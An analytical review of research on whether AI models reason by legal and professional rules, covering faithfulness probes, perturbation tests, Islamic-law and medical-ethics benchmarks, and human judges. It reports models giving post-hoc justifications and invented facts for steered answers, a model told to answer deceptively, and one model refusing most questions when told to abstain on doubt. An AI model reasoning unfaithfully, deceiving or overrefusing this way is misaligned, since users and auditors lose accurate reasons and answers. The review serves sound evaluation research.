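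Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on simple problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. On average, the model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before stating its verdict, which came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. It committed to wrong answers as well as right ones, so δ measures what the model will answer, not whether the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues say that early commitment doesn't prove the remaining text unfaithful. Once a model has written down an even sum, we would expect it to be committed to "even" before it reaches the last line.

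### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a model commits to an answer depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared probes of their hidden states and forced answers with a separate language model that tried to identify the answer from the written reasoning. On general exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the separate model could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable from the hidden states and from the text at about the same rate. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the two kinds of question.

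One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the text mentioned a relevant difference between two versions of the language.

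Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the sentence that most increased a model's confidence. On average, this sentence was closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end. The models often kept checking and expressing doubt after it, but this had little effect on the answer.

The researchers then corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed intact in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison somewhat inflates the figure for the later text, because the model could still read the intact first half when the second half was corrupt. The study also kept only problems where written reasoning had helped, so the results are weak evidence about questions that a model can answer at once.

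The evidence closest to a normative question comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes on the hidden states of five small models just before the models began to reason. One task was to judge whether a social behaviour was acceptable. The probes scored at least 0.993 AUC on that task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and between 0.688 and 0.878 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on the social questions but helped most models on deduction.

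These results make it more plausible that a model decides a simple deposit dispute before it writes anything. But the timing doesn't show why the model reached its verdict. It may have applied the 30-day limit before it began to write, or it may have sided with the landlord because the landlord was asking.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether models committed to a verdict before naming the authority. They found no instance of this in their human rights cases, but the test could hardly have detected it, because models usually named the article in their opening sentence and the first measurement came only at the end of that sentence. They also measured how often each model named the article again after committing, which ranged from 20% to 70% on the original human rights cases. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict most often after a swap but was among the models less likely to repeat the article's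 name, and a model can use an article without repeating its name, or the reverse.

### Which sentences move a criminal verdict

Sentence resampling tests whether a given sentence in the model's written reasoning affects its verdict. The tester replaces the sentence with a different one that the model might have written, lets the model continue from there, and repeats this many times. If the share of guilty verdicts changes a lot, the original sentence mattered. The test works only if the replacement differs in the respect the tester cares about. The result also includes the effects of everything that follows from the new sentence, so the method cannot isolate a single legal step.

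JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried this in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. They had a language model write 92 criminal cases and concentrated on 18 ambiguous ones, where three to seven of ten attempts ended in a guilty verdict. The most influential sentences were mostly those that recalled facts, whereas in earlier work on mathematics they had been those that planned the solution or reconsidered a step.

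One defendant, Brooks, had 47 grams of cocaine and said it was for personal use. In the invented jurisdiction, possessing more than 28 grams creates a presumption of intent to sell, which the defendant can rebut. The researchers interrupted a small reasoning model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it give a verdict. The model shifted sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia, then back towards neutral after one that gave Brooks's innocent explanations. In some cases its leaning reversed partway through, and large shifts could come even in the last few sentences.

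So the written reasoning seems to have influenced the verdict, which counts against simple post-hoc rationalisation. This influence is weaker evidence that the model followed the rule. In the reasoning the researchers print, the model leans towards innocence because the evidence "isn't conclusive of distribution intent". But the presumption requires Brooks to rebut the inference of intent, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove intent conclusively. Raising the threshold to 50 grams while keeping everything else the same would test whether the presumption affects the verdict.

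The project also trained probes to predict the forced verdict from hidden states. For up to 95% of sentences in new cases, the best kind of probe correctly predicted which way the model was leaning after that sentence. But the probes did not transfer well to other kinds of judgement, and different measures of a sentence's importance picked out different sentences. JeaniceK and colleagues ran some of these measures on different models, which may partly explain the disagreement.

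### Right verdicts from the wrong words

The most detailed audit of legal verdicts looks at combinations of words in the case itself. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They picked ten phrases from each case, hid every possible combination of them, and recorded how strongly the model favoured a given verdict each time. Ten phrases give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of a case. From these scores they calculated the effect of each phrase and each combination. In the simplest form, the joint effect of phrases A and B is

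I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

where v is the score for the verdict when only those phrases are visible.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading, such as descriptions of what someone else did. A combination that has an effect only when all its phrases are present counts as reliable if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For combinations where any one phrase is enough, the researchers split the effect among the phrases.

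In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but only 41.5% of the total effect was reliable. "Bit" and "slightly injured" rightly supported the verdict, but so did "with a shovel", with an effect of 0.93, although Bob used the shovel. BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, reached the right verdict with 44.5% reliable effects. Across five datasets and four models, including two general-purpose ones, Chen and colleagues found that over half of the effects were unreliable.

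The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems that correct verdicts were reached by a wrong method. It ignores the sign of each effect when adding them up, so two forbidden phrases that cancel each other out still lower the score. In Andy's case, "death" had an effect of −1.04, which more than offset the shovel. The researchers treat widespread cancelling as a sign of noise, but some legal rules require it. Suppose "day 40" alone lowers the landlord's score by 3, "no address" alone has no effect, and the score returns to zero when both appear. The joint effect is then 0 − (−3) − 0 + 0 = 3, which cancels the effect of the late date, as the exception requires.

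The labels also involve legal judgement. Andy and Bob had deceived Charlie together, and some legal systems can hold one participant responsible for what another does, which would make the shovel relevant. Hiding phrases also produces strange texts, and the method assumes that a model's responses to them show how it handles the complete case. Finally, the method scores the words of the verdict itself, so it only weakly supports the researchers' broader doubts about long chains of reasoning.

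A simpler result from the same study is more convincing. Two men robbed Andy at knifepoint, and SaulLM judged it a robbery when Andy was a judge, lawyer or policeman, but not when he was a programmer or volunteer. For the volunteer, the verdict was "not mentioned". This is an ordinary perturbation test, and the model failed it because Andy's occupation should not affect the verdict. Yet more than 80% of the effects were reliable for both the judge and the volunteer, so the percentage was a poor guide to whether an irrelevant word could reverse the verdict.

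### From a readable signal to a cause

Hidden states contain much information that a model doesn't use. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe could identify the correct answer from the hidden states with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model answered wrongly. A probe can also find information that the model has only just written down. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicted a model's decision hardly better than the text alone did through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, but their score jumped to 0.976 at the end. The decision may have formed late, or the probe may be detecting what the explanation has already stated.

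*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model uses the signals that a probe detects. The researchers instructed a model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe to measure its internal representation of truth. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of simpler components and removed a few at a time. Removing components that mattered to the probe but not especially to the model's output flipped 6% of answers. Removing the same number that mattered to both flipped 13%, and removing a larger set flipped up to 27%. Removing random components flipped 1%. So a probe can be accurate while relying mostly on signals that contribute little to the model's answer.

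Changing a model's hidden states gives stronger evidence than only reading them. Cox and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on models deciding whether to use a software tool. The intervention flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

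These experiments show that a signal present before the reasoning can influence the answer. They do not show that a legal authority produced the signal, because the researchers intervened on the answer itself. To test the authority's role, a researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the rule. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, could do this. Sadhu and colleagues suggest this method but did not try it.

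In the deposit dispute, suppose the model reads the day-20 case under a 30-day statute and correctly answers "keep", then reads it under a 10-day statute and correctly answers "return". Partway through the 30-day run, the researcher replaces the hidden states that represent the limit with those from the 10-day run. If the verdict changes to "return", the represented limit helped to determine it. The same replacement should not change the verdict in a day-5 case, because a day-5 list is on time under both statutes. Copying the hidden states that represent the tenant's job should not change the verdict in either case.

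It is hard to find hidden states that represent the limit and can be copied without also copying the verdict, which the same numbers may already encode. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also repeats Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's warning that patching shows a causal contribution in one particular setup, not the model's whole procedure. A successful patch on the 30-day limit would not show whether the exception for a missing address works the same way.

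## What do tests on religious jurisprudence and professional codes show?

Sunni Muslims recognise four main schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They often agree, but they can rule differently on the same question because they treat the sources differently. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet Muhammad offered one for the Najashi, or Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools treat this as a privilege of the Prophet that sets no example for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools reply that two reliable reports establish the practice, and that anyone who calls it a privilege has to prove it.

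A model can therefore give opposite answers to this question and be right both times, if the question names a different school each time. The school is a natural thing for a tester to swap because the facts stay the same and the law books show how the verdict should change.

### Legal causes and analogies

Jurists look for the legal cause of a ruling (*'illah*), the feature of a case that gives rise to it. They can then extend the ruling by analogy (*qiyas*) to new cases with the same feature. For example, one Hanafi book rejects the sale of "one of two garments" because the buyer and seller could quarrel over which one they meant. The same reasoning applies to the sale of "one of two cars", but no longer applies once the parties have agreed on the red one.

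Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim*, writes some of these rules as logic. Muslims wash before prayer, but in some circumstances they may purify themselves with clean dust instead:

dust allowed = impure AND prayer time has begun AND dust available AND (no water OR valid excuse)

The part in brackets is the candidate legal cause, and the rest are conditions. Jurists also recognise preventives, which are facts that suspend a ruling even though its cause is present.

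A program could generate test cases from this formula, but the tester would have to choose among them carefully. Five yes-or-no facts give 32 combinations, and the formula allows dust in only three, so a model that always answered "no" would score 91% on the full set. Abdelwahab also reuses the formula's result in the rules for prayer to test whether a worshipper is pure. Taken literally, this would bar anyone who was already pure from praying, so gold labels generated from it would be wrong.

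### Missing knowledge or missing method

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions from 38 books, covering seven Sunni and Shia schools. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of its answers fully correct. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers on four of the 13 tasks when the prompt included worked examples.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
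|---|---|---|---|
| List the exact conditions of a ruling | 47.1 | 38.2 | 35.3 |
| Say which other jurists an author mentions | 47.0 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| Explain the legal cause of a ruling | 77.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Apply a ruling to new facts | 50.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 |

Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can reason fluently about broad principles while lacking precise knowledge of the texts. The first two tasks mostly test memory. For one question, the model has to list the conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa sets for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that arrive later. The prompt names the book and page where the conditions appear but doesn't include the text. A good jurist without the book might fail too, so failure would be little evidence of poor reasoning. To test the method, a researcher would have to supply the conditions and ask whether a particular sale meets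 them.

The high scores for explaining legal causes are also weak evidence that models follow a method. The books and their commentaries often state the cause, so a model may be recalling it, and Elmahjub and colleagues graded only the final answers. Applying a ruling to new facts comes closer to testing method, but that task has just 12 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got ten right without worked examples and seven with them.

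Another problem with the overall score is that it gives all 13 tasks equal weight, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. In the larger task, the model has to say whether a given book discusses a given topic. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 98% on it after seeing examples, perhaps because the answer is nearly always yes.

Elmahjub and colleagues also put false assumptions into 51 of the questions. With examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B accepted 86.27% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 7.84%. According to the abstract, six models accepted more than 40%, but the detailed results show five. Forty-five of the assumptions concern a book's author, school or period, and only six misstate a legal rule, for example by requiring four male witnesses to a marriage. The results therefore show that some models accept false statements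 about books, but provide very little evidence about whether models would accept a false rule.

### Answering for a particular school

Atif and colleagues asked six models 120 questions about worship and family life, in English and in Arabic, requesting the ruling of each Sunni school. GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, and tied for first in Arabic with 28%. Its ranking deserves some caution because GPT-4o also drafted the questions and reference answers and graded the results. All six models are also now old.

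In English, GPT-4o's answers were fully correct 56% of the time for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki school. Atif and colleagues suspect that Hanafi material is more common online. The gap resembles the one between majority and minority rules in American law. The Maliki score may be low because the model hasn't learned the Maliki ruling, or because it has learned it but gives the Hanafi one anyway. A tester could find out which by checking whether the wrong Maliki answers match the Hanafi ruling, and then supplying the Maliki rule in the prompt.

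The researchers also told three of the models to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions in Arabic and 20% in English. It knew less in Arabic, but when it had to answer, only 23% of its Arabic answers were completely wrong. Refusing that many questions avoids errors but doesn't show that the model can tell which answers it knows. The prompt also told models to leave out proofs from the Qur'an and the Prophet's practice, which removed the reasons an examiner would want to check.

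In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) tested which Sunni school of law a model favours when the question doesn't name one. They gave 26 models 800 multiple-choice questions, each with one ruling from each of the four schools. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference after they corrected for the number of tests, but this conflicts with their own figures. Claude's chi-squared value, which measures departure from an even split, was 16, while GPT-5.1's Hanbali share implies a value of at least 48 if it answered all 800 questions.

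An even split between schools would not show that a model follows a method. A model that chose at random would split its answers evenly, while a careful Maliki jurist would choose the Maliki ruling every time and look more biased than any of the models. Someone who follows the Maliki school needs a model that can apply Maliki law consistently. Abdelaal and colleagues also asked questions that name a school, and models sometimes answered these with another school's ruling.

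### Dividing an estate

Inheritance is much closer to the deposit rule, because the facts usually determine one answer. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, built 12,500 Arabic inheritance cases that follow the majority opinion. To solve one, a model has to:

- identify the relatives who could inherit;
- remove those whom other relatives block;
- assign the shares;
- adjust them if they don't add up to the whole estate.

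Suppose a woman dies and leaves only her mother and a daughter. The mother's fixed share is 1/6 and the daughter's is 1/2, so 1/3 of the estate remains. Nobody else has a claim to it, so the two heirs divide it in proportion to their shares, an adjustment called *radd*. Their shares are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the mother ends up with 1/4 and the daughter with 3/4. The table shows what happens under the usual Sunni rules if the woman leaves one more relative.

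| Additional relative | Mother | Daughter | Additional relative's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | none |
| Half-brother through her mother | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Full brother | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Son | 1/6 | 5/18 | 5/9 |

The two brothers would make a good perturbation test. Adding the half-brother is an immaterial change because the daughter blocks him, while adding the full brother is a material change because he takes whatever remains after the fixed shares. A model that had learned only that brothers inherit, or only that daughters block brothers, would get one of the two cases wrong.

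The fixed shares can also add up to more than the estate. If a woman leaves a husband, her mother and two full sisters, their shares are 1/2, 1/6 and 2/3, or 8/6 in total. Everyone's share then shrinks in proportion (*'awl*), so the husband gets 3/8, the mother 1/8 and the sisters 1/2 between them.

Bouchekif and colleagues score the stages separately, so they can distinguish a model that wrongly includes a blocked heir from one that makes an arithmetic mistake. Multiple-choice tests can't separate these errors, and the researchers cite earlier work in which models chose the right option but gave legally invalid reasoning. On the new test, one commercial model scored about 90%, while every open-source model scored below 50%.

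Even with a score of 90%, a model could have a serious gap in its method. Of the 500 test cases, 456 need neither adjustment, and only five need *radd*. A model could solve every simple case, fail every adjusted one, and still score very well overall. The cases also state the heirs plainly. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists debts, bequests and the order in which relatives died among the factors a full solution must consider.

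Missing knowledge probably explains some of the low scores. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves the relevant rules before it calculates the shares. The system won a 2026 competition on inheritance cases, scoring 0.935 out of 1 on the same staged measure. A tester would need to run the same model on the same cases with and without the retrieved rules to find out how much they helped.

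### Rules and judgement in professional codes

Professional codes combine firm duties with duties that need judgement. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, but many codes let them reveal one to prevent a death, and the lawyer has to judge how likely the death is. Engineers must put public safety first, but they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Doctors need a patient's consent, but they must judge how much each patient needs to know. China's rules on assisted reproduction also let clinics use one donor's sperm to impregnate at most five women, a limit as definite as the 30 days in the deposit rule.

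Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested eight models on 986 questions based on 168 articles of Chinese law and regulation. Two of the questions covered the rule that one donor's sperm may be used to impregnate at most five women, and several models gave different answers to the two. The rule and the relevant fact were the same in both questions, so these models clearly failed by changing their answers over an immaterial difference.

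The study's most striking example is harder to interpret. One question asked which of five procedures the rules explicitly prohibit. Several models selected the transfer of a monkey zygote into a woman's womb, but not the gestation of a human embryo in a baboon or the fusion of a horse egg with human sperm. Xu and colleagues argue that anyone who considers a milder procedure prohibited should think the same of more serious ones. But the question asked about explicit prohibitions, and a code can explicitly ban one procedure without mentioning a worse one. The researchers' ranking is also debatable, since they treat putting human liver stem cells into another species as more controversial than the baboon pregnancy. The example comes from a single question, and Xu and colleagues don't say how many models made the mistake.

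In another case, an infertile couple wanted the wife's brother to donate sperm. One of the best models approved and missed that the child's genetic parents would be brother and sister. The model may have answered as if the donor were the husband's brother, which is a more familiar case. A tester could check this by asking about both brothers and comparing the model's reasons. Comparing only the verdicts might not reveal the mistake, because a rule requiring anonymous donation would exclude both men.

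Xu and colleagues say that all the models were poor at citing rules when they gave advice, although the models could recite specific regulations when asked directly. But in their results, DeepSeek-R1 earned the mark for citation on 736 of the 906 open-ended questions, while GPT-4 Turbo earned it on seven. The mark required only a relevant law or principle, so even DeepSeek-R1's result doesn't show that the rules it cited determined its advice.

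Some tests reward imitation even more directly. In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored four models on 51 research-ethics cases by how closely their answers resembled an expert's. The score combined four measures of similarity in wording and meaning. "The researcher must tell the volunteers" and "the researcher must not tell the volunteers" share nearly all their words, so an answer could closely resemble the expert's while giving the opposite advice. An answer would also lose marks for a sound argument that the expert hadn't thought of.

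### Who should get the kidney?

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied a decision on which doctors and ethicists disagree. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged their health by smoking, drinking or taking drugs. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared them with people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

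Models and people agreed about equally that the patient was responsible for the harmful habit, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%. Most models usually chose to allocate the kidney at random.

This gap between judgement and allocation isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. A doctor can believe that a smoker is responsible for smoking and that hospitals shouldn't ration treatment by blame. The models rated allocation based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models apply a consistent principle of equal treatment. The majority human view can't be treated as the correct answer here, because no one in the study was asked to apply a code that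 says blame should count.

Some of the models' choices depended on blame, though. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4% of the time when one patient had known the risks, and 12.6% when that patient had no easy way to know them. Under a strict principle of equal treatment, whether the patient knew the risks would not affect the choice.

The most interesting perturbation involved a hip replacement, where smoking hadn't caused the disease but did make recovery from surgery harder. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku had always chosen at random when patients needed a kidney or treatment for lung cancer, but it gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. A principle that ignores blame but considers how well treatment will work could explain both results. Only a few models changed this much, and the shift across all the models was not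 statistically significant.

This would be a better test of method if the prompt supplied a code. One version could include a hospital policy that counts past smoking against a patient, and another could include a policy that doesn't. A model that follows the supplied policy should change its allocation.

AI companies also write codes for their own models, which complicates the test. These codes typically combine fixed prohibitions with broader aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model that chooses at random under both hospital policies may be ignoring the supplied rule or following a rule against unfair treatment that its developer ranks higher. The tester has to establish which code takes priority before writing the gold label. Replacing one clause of the developer's code in the prompt may not distinguish these two explanations, because the model may still act on the version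 it learned in training.

### When nobody has tidied up the case

In most of these tests, somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Real clients and patients tell longer stories, and the professional has to find the relevant facts in them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six models and ordinary people do this. Assessors read pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally relevant features of a case.

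On 12 published cases, four of the six models did better than the ordinary people and none did worse. The researchers then used 12 unpublished cases with less morally loaded language and with the relevant facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. On these, three models did worse than the ordinary people and none did better.

The change was real but modest. Kilov and colleagues' estimates imply that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the ordinary person's about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones. The ordinary people had an advantage, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than the ordinary people, either because their training didn't help with these cases or because the assessors, who were members of the public, didn't recognise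 better moral analysis.

Kilov and colleagues think that tests with tidy cases overestimate models' moral reasoning. Their results fit this view, but the second set of cases was new as well as untidy, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't rely on remembered examples. A tester could separate these explanations by writing a tidy and an untidy version of each new case. Some critics of MoReBench pointed out that a model can list a relevant feature without using it, so it would also help to ask for a verdict, change one of the buried facts, and see whether the verdict changes.

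## Do human judges and professionals meet this standard, and does it matter?

The people AI models might assist or replace do not always follow their profession's method either. Researchers know most about judges, partly because judges publish reasons that others can compare with their decisions.

### Deciding first and finding reasons afterwards

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), the American judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he waited for a "hunch" and only then looked for statutes and precedents, as Kancelaria Skarbiec's *First the Hunch, Then the Law* recounts. Jerome Frank thought judges work in much the same way.

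The legal realists turned observations like this into a theory. Brian Leiter's *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence* (1997) identifies their shared claim that judges respond primarily to the facts of a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, they explained this by arguing that in most cases that reach court, legitimate legal reasons would support more than one decision, so something else, such as a sense of fairness, must explain the judge's choice. *The Positive Foundations of Formalism* (2014) traces this idea through later theories, including many political scientists' view that ideology matters more than law.

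The best experimental support comes from the war-crimes appeal, where sympathy affected federal judges' decisions but the precedent had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, although the law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics, which would count as an admission rate of zero if a model did the same in a planted-cue test.

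The first experiment was small, but Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an appeal of this kind to 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

Judges can also omit a legal influence from the reasons they give. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. But *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found that precedent seemed to affect their decisions significantly, though they rarely mentioned it in their reasons.

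These experiments show that written reasons can omit something that affected the decision, but not that the judges had decided before they began to reason. Sympathy may have made some arguments seem stronger as the judges worked through them, and the judges may then have reported those arguments sincerely.

### The formalist reply

Schauer (1988) explains in *Formalism* that formalism involves the idea that rules narrow the decision-maker's choice. A formalist can accept that some judges depart from the rules and still hold that legal training usually keeps judges within them.

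The best evidence for this reply comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. They gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Like the public, the judges were culturally divided on issues such as climate change and marijuana, but the researchers detected no cultural bias in the judges' or lawyers' answers to the legal problems. The public's answers did follow their cultural values, and the students showed almost as much bias.

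Both sets of results can be true. Kahan and colleagues tested cultural loyalties, while Spamann and Klöhn tested sympathy for one person, and lawyers may learn to set aside cultural loyalties but not sympathy. It is hard to speak of a single human standard, though, because law students followed the law more closely than judges in the war-crimes appeal but were more biased than judges on the statutory problems.

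Realism is also limited, because it is mainly a claim about disputes that people think are worth litigating. A judge can decide the day-20 deposit case without a hunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best social-scientific models predict judges' decisions only slightly better than a coin toss, so researchers who distrust the official reasons do not yet have a reliable substitute for them.

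### What the comparison can justify

If judges let their sympathies influence their rulings without mentioning them in their opinions, that does not excuse a model that does the same. A tenant still has a complaint when the model sides with the landlord because the landlord was the one asking. The fault may do more damage in a model, because one model could repeat the same bias in every court that used it. Judges have different habits, and colleagues or appeal courts can correct some of them.

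Human results are more useful for checking the test. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that it is pointless to recommend procedures that people cannot follow, because "ought" implies "can". If a test required written reasons to report every influence on a verdict, probably no judge would pass. Yet Rachlinski and Wistrich, who review many irrelevant influences on judges, still call judges excellent decision-makers on the whole. Such a test would measure self-knowledge, not legal competence. It could still be worth running on a model, for instance to find out whether an auditor can rely on the model's stated reasons, but failing it would not show that the model lacked the legal method.

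People can, however, ignore a litigant's charm. The law students did so in the war-crimes appeal, and Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy on judges in the car accident case. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* describes a study in which instructing judges to follow a text's plain meaning significantly reduced the influence of sympathy. A model that is swayed by charm is therefore failing at something competent people manage at least some of the time.

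### The argument that only results matter

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks that a judge's inner process does not matter. The argument of Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) runs roughly like this:

1. People want courts to produce decisions and opinions that are fair, sound and affordable. A judge's oath, integrity and way of thinking are valuable as means to those results.
2. Experts disagree about what is fair or legally correct, so the practical measure of an opinion is whether it persuades expert readers that its result is right.
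3. A replacement need not be perfect. It has to do at least as well as the average person it would replace.
4. So if a system's opinions persuade expert readers at least as often as an average judge's do, it is good enough to judge, whatever happens inside it.

Volokh proposes a blind contest to test this. A program and, say, ten average judges decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, compares the opinions without knowing which came from the program. One design would write the best possible opinion for each result and then choose the most persuasive:

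chosen result = the r in R with the highest P(M(r))

Here R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P is how persuasive that opinion is. The verdict would depend on the arguments, so this design would not be a pure rationaliser. If the landlord's list went out on day 40 instead of day 20, the landlord's best opinion would be much weaker and the tenant should win. But Volokh's conclusion would also allow a program to side with whoever was asking whenever the law could support either party, as long as it argued well.

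The second premise is doubtful, because an opinion can persuade a reader and still be wrong. If sympathy affects retired judges as it affected the judges in the war-crimes appeal, a program could win the contest by making the party it rules for sound sympathetic. Volokh answers that experienced judges know how to resist manipulation. That is plausible for open appeals to emotion, but less so for an influence that the judges in the experiment never mentioned.

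Persuasion is also a poor measure where a better one exists. Volokh would test fact-finding on cases where the testers already know the truth. By the same reasoning, a gold label is a better measure than a panel's vote when a rule has a clear answer.

Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, objects that the panel is not the only audience. In computer science, two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but whether they count as equivalent depends on which outputs an observer looks at. Washing up by hand and using a dishwasher are equivalent to a child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard, but not to the parent who did the washing.

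Blass argues that a difference is visible to the court system only if someone could appeal because of it. Litigants and the public notice more, including what information a case makes available, how the decision-maker reasons, and how people can take part. Blass concludes that no replacement can be equivalent for everyone, and that reformers should identify what they are giving up. This is a good objection to treating persuasive opinions as the only output. It doesn't show that an inner process matters if the process makes no difference to any observer, so a critic of Volokh still has to say what difference it makes.

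### Cases that nobody has checked

A panel reads only a sample of cases, but the process that produced those opinions also decides all the others. Volokh warns that a program might learn to rely on particular words that happened to accompany success in past cases, and that litigants who found out could put those words in their briefs. If the glitch affected one case in a hundred, a ten-case contest would have less than a 10% chance of including an affected case. Even if one were included, the opinion might still persuade the panel.

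Someone who cares only about results can answer that we should test more results. Volokh suggests giving the program the same case again with a witness's race or sex changed, and adjusting the program if it cannot persuasively explain a different outcome. Nobody can reliably run this perturbation test on a human judge, because the judge would remember the first version.

The answer rebuts the claim that testers must look inside the model, but it also means conceding that a persuasion contest is not enough. Testers cannot try every possible word, so they need some idea of what the process might be to choose which changes to try.

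### Appeals, audits and advice

Other people act on the reasons in a judge's opinion. Suppose a judge rules against a tenant, holding that captioned photographs count as a written list, and an appeal court rejects that holding and sends the case back. The tenant should now win if the holding decided the case, but a judge who simply favoured the landlord may find another reason to rule the same way. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges justified biased decisions by interpreting legal concepts strategically, inferring or denying causation, and drawing different conclusions from the facts.

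On appeals, Volokh's side can reasonably answer that an appeal court reviews the opinion, not the judge's mind, and can reject each bad argument in turn or decide the case itself. A binding ruling also guides later courts regardless of why the first judge adopted it.

The answer works less well for audits and advice. An auditor who read the judges' reasons in the war-crimes experiment would have found no sign of sympathy. A lawyer who relied on those reasons to prepare for the next such appeal would have concentrated on a precedent that had no detectable effect, and one who did the same in China would have neglected precedents that seemed to matter. Anyone who needs to predict or correct a decision-maker needs either faithful reasons or experiments.

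Writing out the reasons for a decision can also improve it. Zenker (2018) describes what lawyers call the "it won't write" phenomenon, in which a view that seemed sound in the judge's head may look unbalanced on paper. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that negative feelings about a defendant had significantly less effect on Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from the extra thought rather than the writing. Delegating the writing to someone else reinforced the bias.

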